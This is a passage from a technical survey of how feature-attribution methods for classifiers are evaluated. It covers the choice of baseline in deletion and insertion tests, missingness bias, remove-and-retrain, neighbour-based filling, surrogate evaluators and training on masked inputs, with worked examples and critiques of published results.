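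| Dataset mean | It has a typical value | The average of electrons and positrons has a charge near zero, which neither particle has |
| Blur | It has lost its fine detail | A lightly blurred photograph can still get a high probability for its class |
| Noise | It could have any value, whatever its neighbours are | A random pixel may happen to match the original |
| Local shuffling | It has lost its position but not its colour | A model that recognises flamingos by their pink would still see pink |
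| Another real example | It has the other example's value | A mixture of two real cases may be impossible |
| Inpainting | It is whatever the surroundings suggest | An inpainting model replaces snow with more snow |

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give the example of blood sugar in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. If a medical model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, setting the level to zero indicates danger instead of removing information. Haug and colleagues point out that zero is just as unsuitable for a category coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3, because it stands for one of the categories.

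A black baseline also hides the importance of anything black. Integrated gradients gives a black pixel a score of zero, even if it belongs to the object, because its distance from the baseline is zero. Sturmfels and colleagues show this for a killer whale, whose black parts score zero. The deletion test has the same problem, since replacing black pixels with black leaves the photograph unchanged. A ranking that put the whale's black parts first would have a flat curve at the start and a poor score, even if the classifier relied on them.

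Any other constant colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. Papers also differ on which colour "zero" is. Many networks subtract the average colour of the training images from a photograph before processing it. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) note in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero after this step. Their zero is therefore a grey close to the dataset mean, not black.

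Moving every pixel as far as possible from its original value avoids a blind spot for a particular colour. But the result resembles a photographic negative and, as Sturmfels and colleagues observe, still contains a lot of information about the original.

A blur removes information only if it is strong enough. Brunke and colleagues found that Gaussian blurs with standard deviations of 3 and 5, which earlier studies had used, could leave the probability of the class well above zero, so they used 10. Blurring also barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so it alters edges and texture more than smooth areas. Neighbouring columns in a table are usually unrelated, so Haug and colleagues averaged the blur over 1,000 random column orders. The resulting attributions performed almost the same as those with a constant baseline.

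Averaging over many baselines reduces the effect of accidental matches. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, averages the attribution over real examples from the training data. This avoids relying on one colour or one example as the baseline, but it needs more computation to give stable scores.

Inpainting produces the most natural images, but it can restore the evidence that the evaluator meant to remove. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) consider a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, but when the evaluator removes the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, and the classifier still predicts a husky. If the evaluator removes the dog instead, the inpainting model may add more snow in its place.

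### The best ranking for a linear model

The two-feature example follows a general rule. In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, replacing $x_i$ with the baseline value $x'_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

whatever the other features are. As in any additive model, the best deletion order sorts the features by their effects, largest first. The effect is also the score that integrated gradients gives each feature when it uses the same baseline.

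Picard and colleagues prove a special case of this rule and then try to extend it to noise. They state in Proposition 3.1 that gradient × input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (which scores a feature by how much the output drops when it is missing) all give the best possible deletion score when the baseline is zero. The proposition is correct because, with this baseline, all four methods rank the features of a linear model by $w_i x_i$.

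Proposition 3.2 concerns a perturbation that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. It says that the best methods are then gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, which rank the features of a linear model by their weights $w_i$. This conclusion has the wrong sign. The noise averages one half, so perturbing a feature raises the expected output by $w_i/2$, and a positive weight makes the output go up. If $u_i$ is the feature perturbed at step $i$, the expected deletion score, which they define as the sum of the outputs after each of the $d$ steps, is

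$$d\,f(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}.$$

The multiplier $d-i+1$ is largest for the first feature and falls by one at each step, so the total is smallest when the features with the lowest weights come first. The proof in the paper's appendix puts the highest weights first, which gives the largest total and so the worst deletion score. In the two-feature model, gradient saliency ranks $x_2$ first because it has the larger weight, 3. Perturbing the features in that order takes the expected output from 7 to 8.5 to 9, while the reverse order takes it from 7 to 7.5 to 9. The paper's corollary for insertion has the same error when the perturbation is noise.

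The result depends on the mean of the noise. If the mean were negative, gradient saliency would indeed give the best order, and if it were zero, the expected output would never change and every order would tie. The proposition also doesn't describe the paper's experiments, which replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. If the replacement noise averages one half, the best order sorts features by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which puts $x_1$ first in the two-feature model. The baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ are still enough to show the paper's broader claim that the best ranking depends on the baseline even for a linear model.

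Gradient saliency may be the wrong kind of method for this test. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* argues that a weight and a weight multiplied by its input are both valid explanations of a linear model, but with different goals. The weight measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the feature, and the product measures how much the feature contributes to the output. A deletion test with a zero baseline rewards only the product.

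### Eleven baselines on image networks

To see how much the baseline matters in practice, Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 11 baselines:

- a single colour, which was zero, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the photograph itself;
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
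- the original pixels, shuffled across the whole image or only within a small area;
- the photograph with its spatial frequencies scrambled, in either their strengths or their positions.

The deletion ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline. Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could therefore favour a particular method by choosing a suitable baseline. This could happen unintentionally if the researcher tried a few baselines and reported the one that gave the clearest result.

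Across 14,000 explanations, insertion's ranking of the methods changed far less from one baseline to another than deletion's did. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is a misleading sign of reliability. They measure how unusual an image is for the network by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. By this measure, the all-baseline image at the start of insertion is far from anything in the training data. They suggest that insertion rewards whichever method brings the image close to the training data in the fewest steps, and that the same methods do so whatever the baseline.

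Their main evidence comes from the steps that make up 80% of the area under each curve, a cut-off they chose. They checked how unusual the images were at those steps, and found that the insertion images were out-of-distribution while the deletion images were close to the training data. Some of this contrast follows from the shapes of the curves. A deletion curve is high only while the photograph is nearly intact, so most of its area has to come from fairly ordinary images.

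Deletion scores can still be misleading. They depend mostly on when the model's output falls, because later steps add little to the area under the curve, and the output may fall because the altered image looks strange.

The stability of insertion also depended on the network. Picard and colleagues repeated the experiment on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with 9 baselines and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was as unreliable as before, and insertion was much more sensitive to the baseline than it had been with the ResNet-50. The researchers suspect that the transformer's design and the altered images used in its training are responsible.

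Blücher and colleagues proposed the symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, partly to make rankings of attribution methods less dependent on the baseline. Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods and found that its rankings still changed with the baseline. They think the earlier results looked more stable because those tests lacked baselines that remove a lot of information.

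### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove the information in a region while keeping the image close to the training data. They measure removal by how far the network's logits, its class scores before conversion to probabilities, fall as the baseline replaces the photograph. None of the existing baselines did well on both criteria, because those that removed more information also produced images less like the training data.

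A network can still respond to a plain or noisy image. When Picard and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on images made only of a baseline, it confidently predicted a class for most of them. Brunke and colleagues add that even an input of all zeros can activate a ResNet-50, because many of its layers add constants.

The measure of removal also has a weakness. A baseline can lower the logits by making the image unfamiliar to the network, and so appear to remove information that is still there. The trade-off may therefore be partly a result of how Picard and colleagues measured it.

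The shape of the removed region matters as well as what fills it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* tested six attribution methods on ImageNet, using zeros and noise as baselines. With both baselines, removing random pixels at first lowered the class score faster than removing the top-ranked ones. Three gradient-based methods that pick out scattered pixels also did better than three that pick out connected regions. Scattered holes disrupt an image more, so changing the baseline alone can't make the comparison between the two kinds of heatmap fair.

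Picard and colleagues propose a baseline made for each network. It is an image that produces no activity in the network's penultimate layer, so that only the constants of the last layer remain in the class scores. They search for it with an optimisation method that describes an image by its spatial frequencies:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\bigl\|\,f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\|_2^2.$$

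Here $r$ holds the average strength of each frequency in the dataset, which stays fixed, and $\varphi$ holds the phases, which determine where the patterns appear. The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns these into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the part of the network up to the penultimate layer. Every photograph gets the same baseline, so it can't restore the snow behind a particular husky. The baseline images differ greatly between networks, because each network has learned its own features.

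This baseline removed more information than the others at a given distance from the training data, but the comparison favours it. An image with no activity in the penultimate layer scores well on removal almost by construction. The same property limits its distance from the training data, because the nearest training image is the one with the weakest activity in that layer, though even that image may be some distance away. The search also optimises the complete baseline image, while most points on a curve are measured on mixtures of that image and a photograph.

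Picard and colleagues judged the baseline only by this trade-off. They didn't show that it ranks attribution methods more accurately, or that rankings under it would agree with those from another equally defensible baseline. They also acknowledged that the search may not find the best solution.

### When the method and the test share a baseline

For a linear model, integrated gradients gives the best possible ranking if it uses the same baseline as the test. A method may therefore score higher than another because its baseline matches the test's, even if the other describes the model just as accurately relative to a different baseline.

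As an example, the table gives the mean insertion ABC, in GeV, for the three kinds of reference that Hama and colleagues tried in their collision experiment.

| Method | Similar collision | Random collision | Average collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | **18.54** | **30.39** | **23.52** |
| Integrated gradients | 18.29 | 28.43 | 21.55 |
| LIME | 17.32 | 27.01 | 11.89 |
| Input × gradient | 7.62 | 14.68 | 21.61 |

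LIME scores far better than input × gradient when the baseline is a similar or random collision, but far worse when it is the average collision. Input × gradient doesn't use a reference, but Hama and colleagues had standardised the inputs so that each feature averaged about zero. Multiplying a derivative by the input is therefore nearly the same as multiplying it by the distance from the average collision. So the method happens to share the test's baseline in the average column, where it scores about the same as integrated gradients. KernelSHAP leads in all three columns, so the baseline changed only the order of the weaker methods.

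In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) compared their method with ten others on six ImageNet networks, using blur to hide pixels. Blur Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over progressively blurred versions of the image, had the best insertion and deletion areas of the ten. On ResNet-18, its insertion score was 0.563, compared with 0.492 for FRInGe and 0.415 for ordinary integrated gradients. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that Blur Integrated Gradients may have scored well because both it and the test use blur. This explanation favors their own method, which scored lower even though they had tuned it partly on these two areas. Repeating the test with a replacement other than blur would show how much of the lead comes from the shared use of blur.

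Sturmfels and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they varied only the baseline of integrated gradients. They removed the top-ranked pixels of 1,000 photographs, either by blurring them or by replacing them with the mean. Attributions that used a blurred baseline did particularly well in the blurring test. They wondered whether attributions that used a noise baseline would also do better in a test that used noise, but left this for later work.

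Evidence from tabular data suggests that such a gain isn't automatic. Haug and colleagues ran four attribution methods with six baselines on five datasets, then replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the model's performance fell. Attributions based on uniform noise often did little or no better than a random control, even though the test itself used noise. Those based on averages of the training data generally did well, but no baseline was best in every case. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise produces values unlike the real data, which would make the attributions themselves worse, regardless of the test.

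Brunke and colleagues found a clearer exception on a photograph of a flamingo. They compared a heatmap from RISE, which hides regions with the mean colour, with one from Grad-CAM by removing the most relevant pixels first. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM when the test replaced pixels with the same mean colour and better when it used a blur, so matching the baseline didn't help RISE. They chose this one photograph to illustrate the reversal, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

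Interactions between features can also cancel the advantage of a match. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* argues that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting features to zero, should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that track probability. This holds if features contribute separately. In the "or" model with two redundant pairs, however, setting any single feature to zero changes nothing, because the other feature in its pair remains. A method that zeroes one feature at a time would give all four features the same score, so their ranking would depend on how it broke ties.

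Using the same baseline for the attribution and the test is reasonable when the aim is to check one attribution. For example, black pixels are the relevant test baseline for an attribution meant to explain how a photograph differs from a black image. Comparisons between methods become unfair when the test's baseline matches the baselines of some methods but not others. An evaluator can reduce this problem by recomputing each attribution with the test's baseline. This works for integrated gradients and the Shapley value, but not for gradient saliency and Grad-CAM, which have no baseline to change.

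### Baselines as policies

Much of this disagreement is about which baseline represents missing information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* notes that nobody has theoretically justified any baseline as truly uninformative. Hama and colleagues, however, don't think a baseline needs to be uninformative. They call the rule for choosing a baseline a policy, and say that a good policy depends on the study's goals and the model's strengths and weaknesses.

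An attribution always explains the difference between two outputs, and the baseline determines which output the model's prediction is compared with. Someone who asks why a house costs more than a similar one nearby needs that other house as the baseline, while someone who asks why it costs more than usual needs something closer to an average. The two attributions may rank the features differently, and both can be right. A doctor who wants to know what makes the risk unusually high for the patient with low blood sugar could use a healthy level as the baseline.

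Hama and colleagues give an example with two references for the same photograph: a blurred version, and an adversarial image that differs from the photograph in only a few pixels but is classified differently. An insertion test that starts from the blurred version may show that the classification depends on many pixels. A deletion test that moves towards the adversarial image will show that changing a few is enough to overturn it. "Both are correct", they write, because the tests address different issues. The blurred version is suited to studying how the classifier recognises an object, and the adversarial image to studying how easily an attacker could fool it.

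An attribution method can also define the comparison by the model's output instead of by a chosen input such as a black image. Martino and Tschiatschek's FRInGe method starts from a chosen prediction, normally one in which every class is equally likely, and searches for a series of inputs that leads from the photograph to that prediction. The target could instead be a tie between two classes, which would suit someone who wants to know why the network preferred "husky" to "wolf". The attribution then needs no baseline image, but an insertion or deletion test of it still has to replace the missing pixels with something.

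Treating the baseline as a policy explains why two careful evaluations can disagree, but it leaves some choices open. The purpose of an evaluation may rule out zero blood sugar but not determine how wide a blur should be, and Brunke and colleagues show that the width matters. A sensible baseline can also still produce unrealistic inputs when only some features have been replaced. Hama and colleagues paired each house with a similar one partly to avoid such mixtures, and the random pairs of collisions show what can happen without that precaution. When several baselines suit the purpose equally well, a ranking of attribution methods is convincing only if it holds for all of them, or if the evaluator chose one baseline before seeing the scores.

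## Retraining, imputation and surrogate models for missing features

Whatever the baseline, masking can lower a model's performance for two reasons. The mask may hide information the model needs, or it may make the input so unfamiliar that the model fails even though enough evidence is still visible. A deletion curve combines both effects.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 76.68% of the intact ones. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information. About 63 of the 76 percentage points that the first network lost were therefore due to its not having been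 trained on such images.

### Missingness bias

The errors that masking causes also follow a pattern. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16 patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. They call this missingness bias. Predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least salient patches first, and once a quarter of the photograph was missing, the new predictions had little to do with its content. Filling patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a fully blurred photograph showed.

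Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class on masked inputs, $P_{\text{masked}}$, and on intact ones, $P_{\text{intact}}$:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, P_{\text{intact}}\bigr), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

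The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. If a classifier labels half of the intact brain scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37.

Even a perfect classifier can have a bias above zero on this measure. If 60% of the scans show a tumour and the mask hides everything, the best guess is "tumour" for every scan. This gives a bias of 0.51, although the classifier has made no avoidable error.

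Vision transformers (ViTs) are less affected because they can process a photograph without its missing patches. A convolutional network such as a ResNet slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so every position needs a value. A ViT cuts the photograph into patches and turns each into a token that includes its position, and its attention layers can process any number of tokens. An evaluator can therefore drop the tokens of the missing patches instead of choosing a baseline. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small ViT usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the photograph missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples in which ViTs classify the partial photograph correctly and a ResNet-50 doesn't.

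The advantage depends partly on dropping the tokens, since blacking out the patches worked less well on the same ViT. Sridhar and colleagues also show that a ViT fine-tuned on brain scans switched its diagnosis to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible.

Missingness bias can make a deletion test useless for comparing attributions. Jain and colleagues removed patches in four orders: three ranked by LIME explanations and one random. The explanations were of the network under test, a network with the same design but a different random start, and a network with a different design. On the ResNet-50, all four orders changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the ViT with dropped tokens, the order from the network's own explanation changed them fastest, the order from the network with the same design came second, and the other two had little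 effect.

### Remove and retrain

To make the altered images familiar, Hooker and colleagues train new networks on them. Their test, usually called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training image and every test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from a random start on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
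4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and repeat the whole procedure for each attribution method.

A good attribution should make accuracy fall sharply, because the pixels it removes contain information that the new network can't find elsewhere.

Retraining requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections, and tested both removing and keeping the top-ranked pixels. This required 540 altered datasets and, with five networks trained on each, 2,700 training runs.

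Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of gradient saliency that blocks negative signals) did worse than a random ordering on every dataset and at every masking level. They did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad didn't improve the results. The only variants that clearly beat the random ordering were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy estimates before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Without retraining, the three basic methods had seemed to work, because removing their top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy quickly.

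The version that keeps the top-ranked pixels corresponds to an inclusion curve, and it separated the methods poorly. A network retrained on a random tenth of the pixels is only 13 percentage points below its accuracy on intact photographs, so a better ranking has little room to improve on a random one.

Retraining also introduces a new problem, since the new network can learn to recognise a class from the shape of the removed region.

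### Filling in pixels from their neighbours

A cheaper approach keeps the original network and makes the altered images look less strange. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, propose ROAD (remove and debias), which estimates each missing pixel from the eight around it:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k \in A_i} x_k + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k \in B_i} x_k.$$

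Here $A_i$ contains the four direct neighbours of pixel $i$ and $B_i$ the four diagonal ones. A direct neighbour gets twice the weight of a diagonal one, and the eight weights add up to one. If some neighbours are missing, their values are also unknowns, so the evaluator has one equation for each missing pixel and solves them together.

Suppose two adjacent pixels are missing, one on each side of a vertical edge where the brightness jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. Let $p$ be the value on the darker side and $q$ the value on the brighter side. The two equations reduce to $p = q/6 + 0.267$ and $q = p/6 + 0.567$, which give $p = 0.37$ and $q = 0.63$, so the edge remains but is softer. ROAD then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

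Rong and colleagues tested how well the filling hides the mask by training a small network to tell original pixels from replaced ones. The network made almost no errors when the replaced pixels were a constant colour, and many more when they were filled in by ROAD.

For their main result, they ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with and without retraining, and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.84 when they removed the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least relevant first. With a constant colour, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. They concluded that evaluators who use ROAD's filling can skip retraining. Results from more than 1,000 further networks, trained on the larger photographs of Food-101, supported this conclusion. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and no retraining,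 compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

The high correlations show that retraining adds little once the images look natural, but they don't show that either ranking is faithful, because both evaluations use the same filled images. The filling can also restore information that the evaluator meant to remove. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between directly neighbouring pixels is 0.89, so a pixel missing from a patch of blue sky is filled with almost the same blue. As with inpainting, the test then measures only the evidence that the surrounding pixels can't replace.

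### One surrogate for every set of features

A surrogate model replaces ROAR's many networks with one. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, introduced an evaluator of this kind, EVAL-X. For each training example, they hide every feature with probability one half and train the evaluator $q$ to predict the true label $y$ from what is left, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q\bigl(y \mid m(x, r)\bigr)\bigr],$$

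where $r$ is the random mask and $m$ is the same masking function as in the iAUC formula. In the FastSHAP study, Jethani and colleagues instead train the surrogate to imitate the original model $f$, by minimising a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(x) \,\|\, p_{\text{surr}}(\,\cdot \mid m(x, s))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

To see what the best surrogate returns, fix a set $S$ of visible features and their values $x_S$. Many complete inputs share these values, but the surrogate receives the same masked input for all of them, so it has to return one set of probabilities $q$ that suits them on average. Let $\bar f_y = \mathbb{E}[f_y(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ be the original model's average probability for class $y$ over those inputs. The only part of the loss that depends on $q$ is

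$$-\sum_y \bar f_y \log q_y = D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, q) - \sum_y \bar f_y \log \bar f_y.$$

The last term doesn't contain $q$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $q = \bar f$. The best FastSHAP surrogate therefore returns the original model's average output given the visible features.

For EVAL-X, the true label replaces $f(x)$. The average $\bar f_y$ then becomes the share of inputs with label $y$ among those that have the visible values, so the best evaluator returns the label distribution given the visible features, $P(y \mid x_S)$. The two surrogates agree if the original model's probabilities are correct, but can differ otherwise. The argument also requires masks that are independent of the input, because otherwise the pattern of hidden features could provide evidence about the label.

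The answers can differ when only "slow" is visible in the review "boring and slow". The original classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.7 when the other words were replaced with blanks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier gives 0.9 to half of the reviews with "slow" in that position and 0.2 to the other half, and that 60% of these reviews are actually negative. The best FastSHAP surrogate would then return 0.55, and the best EVAL-X evaluator would return 0.6.

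In practice, surrogates only approximate these values. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on artificial data with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 feature subsets. They then used EVAL-X and the separate models to score the features that four selection methods chose on three datasets. EVAL-X gave a lower ROC AUC than the separate models every time, by 0.001 to 0.027. The methods ranked almost the same either way, although the third and fourth swapped places on one dataset.

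Photographs are harder because they have many more subsets of features. In the FastSHAP study, the evaluation model used for the inclusion curves was trained with all subsets of the 196 superpixels equally likely. The number of visible superpixels averages 98 with a standard deviation of 7, so almost every training mask showed between 39% and 61% of the photograph. A mask that shows 10% is 11 standard deviations below the average. The proof covers such masks because they have some chance of occurring, but in practice the training never includes one, so the outputs near the two ends of the curve are extrapolations. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the number of visible features at random, then which ones to show.

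Training a surrogate takes about as much compute as training one ordinary model. It took six hours on CIFAR-10 and 73 minutes on Imagenette. An evaluator can reuse the same surrogate for every attribution method and every point on the curve.

A surrogate can also favour methods that treat missing features the same way it does, just as a baseline can. KernelSHAP scored 0.78 for inclusion on CIFAR-10 when it set missing features to zero and 0.86 when it used a surrogate. The evaluation model was a separate network, but Jethani and colleagues had trained it in nearly the same way as that surrogate, so part of the gain may come from this similarity.

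### Training the evaluated model on masked inputs

Evaluators who control a model's training can prepare it for missing features. Sridhar and colleagues list Hase, Xie and Bansal's *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) among the works that do this. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with a random half of the patches blacked out, which took one normal round of training. The four rankings that had been indistinguishable on the ordinary ResNet-50 gave different results on this one, and the network's own explanation did best. The same training hardly changed the ViT's behaviour, which suggests that photographs with dropped tokens weren't very unusual inputs for the original model.

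In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) imitate the evaluation more closely during training. They pair each batch of ordinary images with a batch in which they blacken or blur regions according to a rough heatmap. They report that the ranking of 12 attribution methods then varied less between test images, although the gain depended on the dataset, the faithfulness measure and the methods. Because these masks follow the image's content, the network may learn to use their shape as a cue.

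Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid that risk with the in-domain single-deletion score. They train the model on images with one patch deleted, at a position that doesn't depend on the image and so carries no information about the class. They then delete each patch of a test image in turn, which produces inputs of the same kind as the training images, and compute the rank correlation between the drops in output and the attribution scores.

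*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* ranks 23 attribution methods, and its results conflict with ROAR's in two ways. It finds that integrated gradients can do better than Grad-CAM-type methods and methods that perturb the input, whereas under ROAR integrated gradients did worse than a random ordering. It also finds that taking the absolute value of the scores makes the results worse, whereas squaring them, which also removes the sign, slightly improved the results under ROAR. The second conflict probably arises because the tests measure different things. Deleting a patch that counts against a class raises the output, so an attribution can't predict the change without the sign. A retrained network can learn from evidence for or against a class, so finding either kind improves an attribution's ROAR score.

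However, deleting features one at a time can't detect redundancy. In the "or" model, no single deletion lowers the output, so there are no drops to compare with the scores. Unlike an inclusion curve, the test also doesn't measure whether a few features are enough to support the prediction.

For users who can query a model but can't train it, Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects its outputs. MCal replaces the logit vector $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are chosen so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the intact input as closely as possible. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. Fitting them separately for each masking level works better than using a single fit.

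On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining the model or changing it to accept missing features did. XGBoost, a tree-based model, has built-in support for missing values, but using it made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets. Sridhar and colleagues take MCal's success as evidence that the bias is often a superficial shift in the outputs. But MCal only applies a linear correction to those outputs. If a network returns nearly the same logits for every heavily masked photograph, no choice of $W$ and $b$ can recover what the visible patches show.

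### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the data

These approaches don't all test the same model. The table compares them for an evaluation of eight attribution methods at five masking levels.

| Approach | Model that makes the predictions | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | The original | None |
| ROAD | The original | None |
| MCal | The original with a linear correction | One linear layer per masking level |
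| ROAR | A new model for each method and level | 200 models |
| EVAL-X or FastSHAP surrogate | One surrogate | 1 model |
| Masked training | A model trained on masked inputs | None, if it replaces ordinary training |

A retrained or surrogate model measures how much information the features contain. The original model may not use all of that information, and the difference is largest when features are redundant. Suppose a lender records an applicant's postcode area and nearest bank branch, each coded as 0 or 1. The two always match, and both values are equally common. The lender's model uses only the postcode, so $f(x) = x_1$. For an applicant with the values $(1, 1)$, the deletion test gives:

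| Predictions from | Removed first | Output after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, baseline 0 | Postcode | 1, 0, 0 | **0.25** |
| Original model, baseline 0 | Branch | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Surrogate | Postcode | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Surrogate | Branch | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.875 |

Evaluation with the original model correctly gives the better score to the ranking that puts the postcode first. The surrogate gives both rankings the same area because it can infer the postcode from the branch. The inclusion areas follow the same pattern. They are 0.75 and 0.25 under the original model, and 0.875 for both rankings under the surrogate. ROAR couldn't separate the rankings either, since a retrained model would use whichever feature was left.

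This is a serious failure for anyone who wants to know how the lender's model works. A regulator may need to know whether the model reads the postcode, and can't use a surrogate to distinguish a model that does from one that reads only the branch. Once the model is in use, an applicant may also move but keep the same branch. The original model then changes its decision, but an explanation that names the branch doesn't show that it would.

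Retraining can even reward the wrong attribution. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, even though the dog's appearance predicts the label better. If a faithful heatmap determines which pixels are removed, the snow goes, and the retrained network does well by learning to recognise the dog. If an unfaithful heatmap ranks the dog highest, the retrained network is left with only the snow, so accuracy falls further and the unfaithful heatmap gets the better score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the original, but they argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. The husky example is an exception, because removing the dog lowers accuracy even though the original model relied on the snow.

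The case for surrogates starts with the unrealistic inputs that the test gives the original model. The model's deletion areas depend on its output for an applicant whose postcode and branch disagree, and the lender has no such applicants. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ make identical predictions for every applicant in the data, so training gives no reason to prefer one of them, and a network's random starting weights may decide which one it learns. A test that gives these functions different scores is measuring behaviour that the data did not determine. The accuracy of 0.5% with random pixels missing shows that this behaviour can dominate the result on photographs. Hooker and colleagues add that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

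For some purposes, the information in a feature matters more than how a particular model uses it. A doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan contain signs of a disease has little use for the fact that one network relied on the left edge of a tumour and not the right. In the FastSHAP study, Jethani and colleagues say that surrogate-based explanations reflect the model's dependence on the information in each feature instead of its algebraic dependence on the feature.

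The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining can be read either way. Each example has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only four features contain the signal $z$, but all 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$ at roughly ten times the strength. Hooker and colleagues tested a ranking that puts the 12 features without signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a completely incorrect ranking.

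But their least-squares model does use those 12 features. The weights that minimise its error are proportional to

$$a_i - d_i\,\frac{a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01},$$

which is generally not zero even where $a_i$ is. The model uses the features without signal to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the others. Removing them disables this subtraction, so the original model really does fail, while a retrained model can estimate the noise from the four features that remain. The test without retraining correctly detects that the original model depends on the 12 features, and ROAR correctly detects that they aren't needed to predict the label.

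Masked training doesn't fully avoid the choice, because it changes what the model uses. The attribution does explain the same model that makes the predictions, and that model has been trained on partial inputs. But to predict well when the postcode is missing, the lender's model has to learn to use the branch, and afterwards it may rely on both. The resulting areas are a fair test of attributions for the new model if the lender deploys it, but they don't show which feature the lender's existing model uses.

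## Scores raised by label leakage and encoding

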